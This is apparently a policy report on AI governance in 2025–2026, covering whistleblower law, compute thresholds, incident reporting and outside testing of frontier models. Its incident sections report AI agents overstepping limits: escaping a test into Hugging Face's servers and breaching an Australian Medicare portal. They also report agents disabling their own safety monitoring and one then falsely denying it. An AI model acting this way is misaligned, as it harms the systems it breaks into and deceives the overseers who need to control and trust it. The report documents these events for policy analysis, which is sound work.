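OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published such a policy in full. Anthropic, in the October 2024 version of its safety framework, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. That second promise is very close to the first request in the Right to Warn letter and goes further than SB 53. All of these measures are voluntary except the internal reporting channel, which California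 law has required of large developers since January 2026.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July the company had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was the technical contact.

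OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

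The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that sensitive details had been removed from material before it was shared. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Nobody outside the dispute has seen enough of the material to say who is right.

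On the known facts, American law would probably not protect them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that California protects reports to government, to law enforcement or within the company, and that he knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety groups. He thought there probably shouldn't be one. New York and Illinois law have the same limit, and Grassley's bill also focuses on reports to officials, Congress and employers. The EU directive protects reports to authorities and, under strict conditions, public disclosures, but a private chat with a researcher at a nonprofit is neither. British law is the most promising for someone in Korbak's position. It treats a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the worker follows an employer-authorised procedure, and OpenAI had asked him to deal with METR. He would still have to show that he had reported a danger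 or a breach and had followed the procedure.

The three would have a much better case in California if they could show that they complained to managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and that their complaints contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove it would have fired them anyway.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. According to Constantin, the letter also described two employees who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Executives were the right people to warn under all of these laws. But if OpenAI had punished the employees, SB 53 would have required them to show reasonable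 cause to suspect a breach of the law or a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Under New York's standard or Grassley's, a substantial and specific danger would have been enough.

### How far the recommendation has got

Whistleblower protections are in force in California and the EU, but have only been proposed at the federal level in the United States. Britain also has a whistleblower law, but it predates the recommendation, so it does not count as uptake. California's law, SB 53, reaches further than a state law normally would because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The 2024 paper set no minimum standard, so SB 53 satisfies the wording of the paper's recommendation for the employees it covers. SB 53 only partly adopts the proposals in the Right to Warn letter, because it gives employees no protected way to raise concerns with the public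 or independent experts.

Critics say the law covers too few people. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" and objected to tying it to incidents as severe as deaths and loss of control. A programmer who isn't covered may notice a danger first and have no right to report it until a law is broken.

The Institute for Law & AI criticises much of SB 53 but partly defends its rules on which employees are protected. It argues that people who work on these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed, and that the wording probably covers most staff whose work touches on safety. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, also think that a generous interpretation by the state could fix many of the law's problems. This is a reasonable defence of how the law treats employees,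 but someone who has to decide today whether to risk her job cannot be sure the law will protect her. It also does little for contractors, who would need either an amendment or a court willing to treat long-term, full-time contractors as employees.

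## What must developers tell governments about models, computing power and incidents?

Whistleblowers can report only what they happen to have seen. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to have "comprehensive insight" into AI development, so they also called for registration of frontier models and their data sets, monitoring of model development and supercomputer use, and incident reporting. Officials can use a register to see which models exist, monitoring to find unregistered ones, and incident reports to learn what has gone wrong. By December 2026 the EU had adopted much of the registration proposal, and the United States had tried monitoring and dropped it. California had an incident-reporting law, but it probably didn't cover the best-known AI incidents of that year.

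### How laws measure a model

The American and European rules all identify frontier models by training compute. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes text split into small pieces called tokens. For most such models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

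An outsider can calculate the same number from the hardware. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a total of 3 × 10²⁶ in about 87 days. An official who knows the size of a data centre and the length of a training run can therefore check a developer's figure, at least roughly.

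California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) tells the state's technology department, when it considers new definitions, to look for ones that are simple, that let developers know early whether the law covers them, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute has these qualities. The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

The laws differ slightly in what they count towards the total. The American state laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The EU also counts the computing power developers use to generate artificial training data, according to recital 111 of its AI Act.

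A fixed threshold becomes more likely to miss a dangerous model as training algorithms improve, and the 2024 paper estimated that they improve by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a developer in late 2026 could match a 10²⁶ model from late 2023 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every threshold for the most powerful models in American or European law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. This is a better proxy for ability, but the adjustment has to be estimated, and a regulator and a company could disagree about the estimate in a way they can't about a count of operations.

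Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models exceeding 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The American order and the computing clusters

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, days after the first version of the scientists' paper appeared. The Federal Register published the official text as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order made these reports compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

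Section 4.2 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected that training against theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

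The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. The rule covered clusters in one data centre that had connections between machines faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. At 40% of full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 29 days to complete a 10²⁶ training run, the size at which a model became reportable.

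Foreign developers can rent American computers instead of buying their own. *House Document 118-75* reproduces President Biden's message to Congress about new record-keeping and reporting rules for foreign users of American cloud computing. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but hadn't finished them when Biden left office.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed another rule, to put reporting on a regular schedule. Every quarter, companies would have had to declare any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The proposal would have raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits a second, and the bureau expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. The bureau never issued a final rule. President Trump rescinded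 the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

No comparable duty has replaced the cluster reports. Trump's voluntary order 14409 doesn't even set a compute threshold for models, as Crowell & Moring point out. California, New York and Illinois don't ask developers where their clusters are or what those clusters can do. In the EU, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report their energy use under a separate efficiency rule. Those reports might help an official find a large cluster, but they wouldn't show whether it was training a frontier model.

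Supercomputer monitoring therefore counts as a reversal in the United States and as no action in the EU. This is a serious gap, because a government that relies on developers' declarations is unlikely to find a developer that doesn't declare. Even under Biden's order, a company could have split a training run among several sites, each below the cluster threshold. It would still have had to report the model, but the hardware reports would not have helped the government check whether it had.

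### Registration in Europe

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what the scientists asked for on registration. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs months ahead, the notice can arrive before training has finished. The Commission must publish a list of these models. A developer may argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that are dangerous.

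Developers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act lists the required contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the computing power and energy used in training, and where the data came from and how the developer selected it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe their safety testing. Developers must publish a summary of the training content.

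The required information covers models, data sets and most of the life cycle. The weakness is that companies keep much of it in their own files until an official asks for it. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when these duties took effect in August 2025.

The Act is vague about how a developer should meet its safety duties, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer can sign it to show that it is complying. Signatories to the safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework, and normally a report on each model's risks by the time of release, without being asked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to prove that it does.

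### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed its stricter predecessor. In between, academics he had convened recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", and the legislature praised their principles in the act's opening findings.

SB 53 sets requirements for two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A *large* frontier developer, one that also has annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework, add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report, and state how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must also send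 California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

The law lets companies decide the substance of these disclosures. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them. The fines apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report a serious incident, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

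New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, largely in the language of California's law, according to CalMatters (2025). She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

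California and New York word their safety framework requirements slightly differently, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks as identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" that risk. A regulator could use New York's wording to demand more specific descriptions, and the state has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules.

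New York also has what officials call registration, but it differs from what the 2024 paper asked for. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every two years. The section doesn't mention models or data sets, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could apparently add both to the form without new legislation.

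A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The office publishes a list of the companies that file, and those companies share its running costs.

New York was still setting up its enforcement in late 2026. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened the registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

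Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a disclosure statement with nearly the same contents as New York's, but companies must renew it every year. They don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until January 2028. Biden's order is no longer in force, but Illinois copied its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* observes.

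None of the three states requires developers to register their models and data with the government, but an older California law, which SB 53 left in place, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. US officials will soon have a list of companies, but nobody in the country keeps the register of frontier models that the scientists described. The EU has a partial version, which is binding and in force.

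### Two models compared

The table covers a hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue that plans to release a general-purpose model in the EU and all three states in early 2027. In one case, the company trains the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and has never used more for any model. In the other, it uses 3 × 10²⁶. The first row shows what Biden's order would have required while it was in force.

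| Regime | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 (2023–2025) | No report on the model, but a report on any cluster above the threshold | Training plans, security, ownership of weights and red-team results, plus the cluster | Federal government |
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks, documentation, summary of training content, serious incidents | The same | AI Office; the public sees the summary |
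| California SB 53 | Nothing | Safety framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incidents | Public sees the first two; Office of Emergency Services gets the rest |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | California's list plus a disclosure statement | As in California, but with the new state office; public list of companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | The same as New York, but no framework until 2028 | Emergency management agency, attorney general and public |

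The smaller model is large by most standards. The EU requires its developer to report it before release, but the three states don't treat the company as a frontier AI developer. California's separate law on training data would still apply.

For the larger model, the company must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training run will cross 10²⁵. It must also have its statements on file in New York and Illinois before it develops or operates the model there. After that, state officials may hear nothing specific about the model until release, unless the company uses it internally and assesses the risk of doing so, or a serious incident occurs. The 2024 paper recommended monitoring model development itself. The 2023 order came much closer to this than the later laws, because under it the government asked companies about planned training runs.

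### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

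The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, as in California's whistleblower rules. Only the fourth kind of incident can require a report before anyone has come to harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California. In the act's whistleblower chapter, weight theft also counts as an incident if it damages property, but the definition that governs companies' reports leaves property out.

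| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
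| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Under the New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour period begins when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has probably happened, so it can't wait until it has finished its own investigation.

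The EU defines serious incidents more broadly. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it causes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks by a model, and gives signatories five days to report them. Signatories have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm.

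### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

OpenAI provided the first real test of these definitions. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

The best-known case is the agents' escape from a test into Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI disclosed in July. SB 53 was in force, but there were no known deaths or injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion, and the weights of OpenAI's own models weren't the target. Deception was the only remaining ground for requiring a report. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company had 15 days to report it. But if OpenAI had designed the test to provoke that behaviour, it could argue that the exception for such tests applied. SB 53 therefore didn't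 clearly require OpenAI to report a break-in by AI agents at another company.

The Medicare case casts more doubt on the idea that disclosure rules keep governments informed. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

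The public accounts don't clearly show that the Medicare breach meets California's definition. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped even if it had been in force, because New York uses the same definition. California also wouldn't have had to pass a report on to Canberra. SB 53 lets officials share reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisation that a model has broken into. Australia's data-breach law requires the body that holds the data to give notice of a breach, but that body can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

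European law probably reached further. OpenAI had signed the Code, which would give it five days to report a serious break-in by one of its models. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although the Commission expects developers of the most powerful models to manage risks throughout a model's life. Article 55, which sets the duty to report, also doesn't say whether an incident in Australia counts. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until 2 August, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach but before Australia knew about the Medicare incident.

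The incidents that best fit California's wording did much less visible harm. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one agent had then falsely denied doing so. That agent interfered with monitoring and deceived its developer, but it is less clear that it used the deception to interfere, or that catastrophic risk rose materially. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

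Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI reported any of these incidents to California, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. Most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from OpenAI's own disclosures and from journalists.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to implementing California's SB 53. It presents the law as a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, they may act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by having companies design and disclose their own safety practices and having the state check their claims.

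In their guide, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should triage incident reports. Officials will struggle to spot a pattern if they receive only three reports a year, but they could miss the report that matters if they receive one for every odd thing an agent does. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and they note that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

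The guide's writers know the field well and have ties to several sides of it. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, was on the guide's advisory group. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a second adviser has moved to OpenAI.

SB 53 appears to do little for the "verify" half of the slogan. The Office of Emergency Services must review companies' incident reports, but the law gives it no power to enter a laboratory, question staff or examine a model. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the law provides for no emergency response. If a report revealed an imminent catastrophe, officials would know sooner but would have no new powers to deal with it. Supporters can fairly reply that legislators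 designed SB 53 to inform later laws, and the Carnegie paper says that it should not be the last word.

Information may also not be shared beyond the state that receives it. New York allows its office to pass incident reports to other government bodies, and Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. The public will get only annual summaries. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. Officials must make the summaries anonymous, and with only a handful of companies involved, they may have to leave out most of the informative details about an incident to avoid identifying the company.

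## Does anyone outside the company test a model before its release?

By December 2026 the leading American developers were letting outsiders test models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had let some of these testers work inside the company. No American law yet required either practice. Outside testers who see a model early enough can find a danger while the company still has time to fix it, whereas officials learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong.

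### Four levels of access

"Outside testing" covers very different arrangements.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Question it as any customer can | Too late to affect the release |
| The model before release | Ask the same questions while the company can still delay or change the model | Can't reveal abilities that the model refuses to show or conceals |
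| White-box and fine-tuning access | Examine the model's internal workings and train it further | May begin only when training is over |
| Presence in the company from the start of development | Follow the training, question staff, see models that only the company uses | Depends on how open the staff are |

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to *require* the last two.

Testers can learn more about a model before its release if they have white-box access, which lets them examine and modify its internals, than if they can only ask it questions. Suppose they want to know whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, but it refuses to answer even after they rephrase the question a hundred times. They can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. If they can fine-tune the model, they can train it on examples of obedient answers until it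 stops refusing, then ask again. If it then gives correct laboratory instructions, a thief who stole the weights could get them too. White-box access also helps with models that recognise a test and behave better during it, because testers can look for signs of that recognition in the model's internal activity. Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case for this access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

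Early outside testing was shallow. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team that later became the nonprofit METR examined versions of the model for signs that it could act autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that the team could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version.

### Government testing by agreement

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release, partly through outside experts. At the Bletchley summit that November, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their next models too. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI made the first formal American agreements, promising the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release.

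Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026 with CAISI, the institute's successor. CAISI agreed to carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Five large developers now had agreements, but Meta did not.

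CAISI's independence has since come into question. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Testers who answer to political staff may find it harder to publish results that conflict with the president's opinion of a company.

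The European Union has gone further towards requiring outside testing. Developers who sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice commit to having independent evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception may matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work. Meta didn't sign the Code.

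### A 30-day window and a secret threshold

The American government's most elaborate testing process comes from executive order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces it to Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. The NSA uses a classified hacking test to decide which models are "covered", and developers who take part can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other "trusted partners" get it. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer start the process by asking about a model it is still building and later help the government choose the partners.

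The order limits the government's early access to thirty days but sets no minimum. A company that plans to give a model to banks and electricity companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April could give the government access at the end of January or on 27 February, and take part in the scheme either way. The order doesn't specify whether "access" includes the model's internal workings or permission to fine-tune it. It doesn't require the company to change its plans if the tests go badly, and section 3 expressly gives no authority for compulsory licences or clearance before release. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that was very good at designing pathogens might never be covered.

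Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House reviewed the finished version with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, just after that deadline, but had no plans to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about the rules and reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the outcome.

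The good reasons for keeping a test of hacking ability secret hardly apply to the procedure around it. A hacker would gain nothing from knowing how many days the government gets with a model or who can see the results. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether a company has followed the framework, and a small developer that isn't in the group can't prepare for it.

Developers may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access, a step the Center for American Progress called unprecedented. This gives other companies a strong incentive to cooperate. But the incentive depends on what the administration wants at the time, and developers can't look up in advance what would count as passing.

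### The September accord and the SI Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order and an accord with AI companies. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the accord contains the safety pledges. Reporters gave the accord various names, including Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but its title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

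The companies made four commitments:

- to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
- to give an internal team the job of overseeing those controls;
- to have an independent outsider assess them;
- to have an independent committee of the board review progress.

The emphasis on hacking reflects the summer's incidents, especially the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's servers. Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Complexity does make inspection harder, which is also a reason to give inspectors more access and time.

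The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force of senior officials. Trump announced it on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It also commissioned a report from the president's scientific advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

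The SI Force has so far worked through meetings and public pressure. It took its first "action" after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (cited in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Congress has passed no law that lets the Force punish a company for ignoring that warning.

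At the December meeting, the six companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce how they planned to introduce the controls. They promised minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

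The 31 December deadline has no legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord as "nonbinding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it when the companies signed. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might conceivably pursue a company that advertised an audit and never held one. But that would be a false advertising case, and a company could avoid it by announcing that it no longer planned to hold the audit.

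The pledges don't set a date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, then release a new model the next morning without breaking its promise. On the adoption scale, the accord is voluntary and only partly matches the recommendation, because it promises an outside auditor but not the access that Bengio and colleagues wanted.

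### Testers inside the company

Two of the six signatories had already gone well beyond the accord. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four "embedded" assessors. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

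| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How much access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who decides to publish | METR; Anthropic has no veto | The assessors |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

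The difference in redaction rights could be large. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so a company that can remove confidential information could remove most of what makes a report useful. Anthropic has promised to keep its redactions narrow, although METR would still need some way to object if it thought they weren't. A warning is also far more useful the week before release than the month after, so an assessor who agrees to wait may lose the chance to influence the decision. On the other hand, OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with different skills, and one may notice what another misses. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

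Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, government inspectors who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position. A bank has to answer its examiners and can't remove them, whereas the METR staff work in the building at Anthropic's invitation, and no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

Embedded assessors also depend on what employees tell them. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact with METR, is disputed, but whatever the truth, the case may make other employees hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward. That would weaken the arrangement even if the contract stayed the same.

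These agreements still come closer to what the 2024 paper recommended than anything governments have arranged. Someone with an employee's access can follow a model from early in training and see how the company uses it internally. But the agreements are voluntary, and the other four signatories of the accord have announced nothing comparable.

### What companies did with the findings

Outside testing improves safety only if someone acts on the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often companies do so.

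They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, they selected 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a possible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Using the companies' standards was sensible because it makes it harder for a company to claim that the researchers invented a problem it never promised to address.

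Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. In 154 cases, or 86%, they found no such response. They also found that policymakers had made some use of 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

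The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on. A company might fix a flaw quietly because a public description would help attackers, or fix it before the evaluator's report came out and see no need to mention it. It might also make a general improvement that deals with twenty findings without naming any of them. The study would count all of these as no response. It also couldn't include results that evaluators gave companies privately and never published, and testing before release may have the most effect through those results.

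Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on what evaluators found. This is a serious problem because governments that rely on voluntary testing depend on companies to act on the results. If OpenAI and Anthropic have been fixing most of what evaluators find, they could easily show it by publishing a list of findings and fixes, withholding sensitive details until each problem is fixed.

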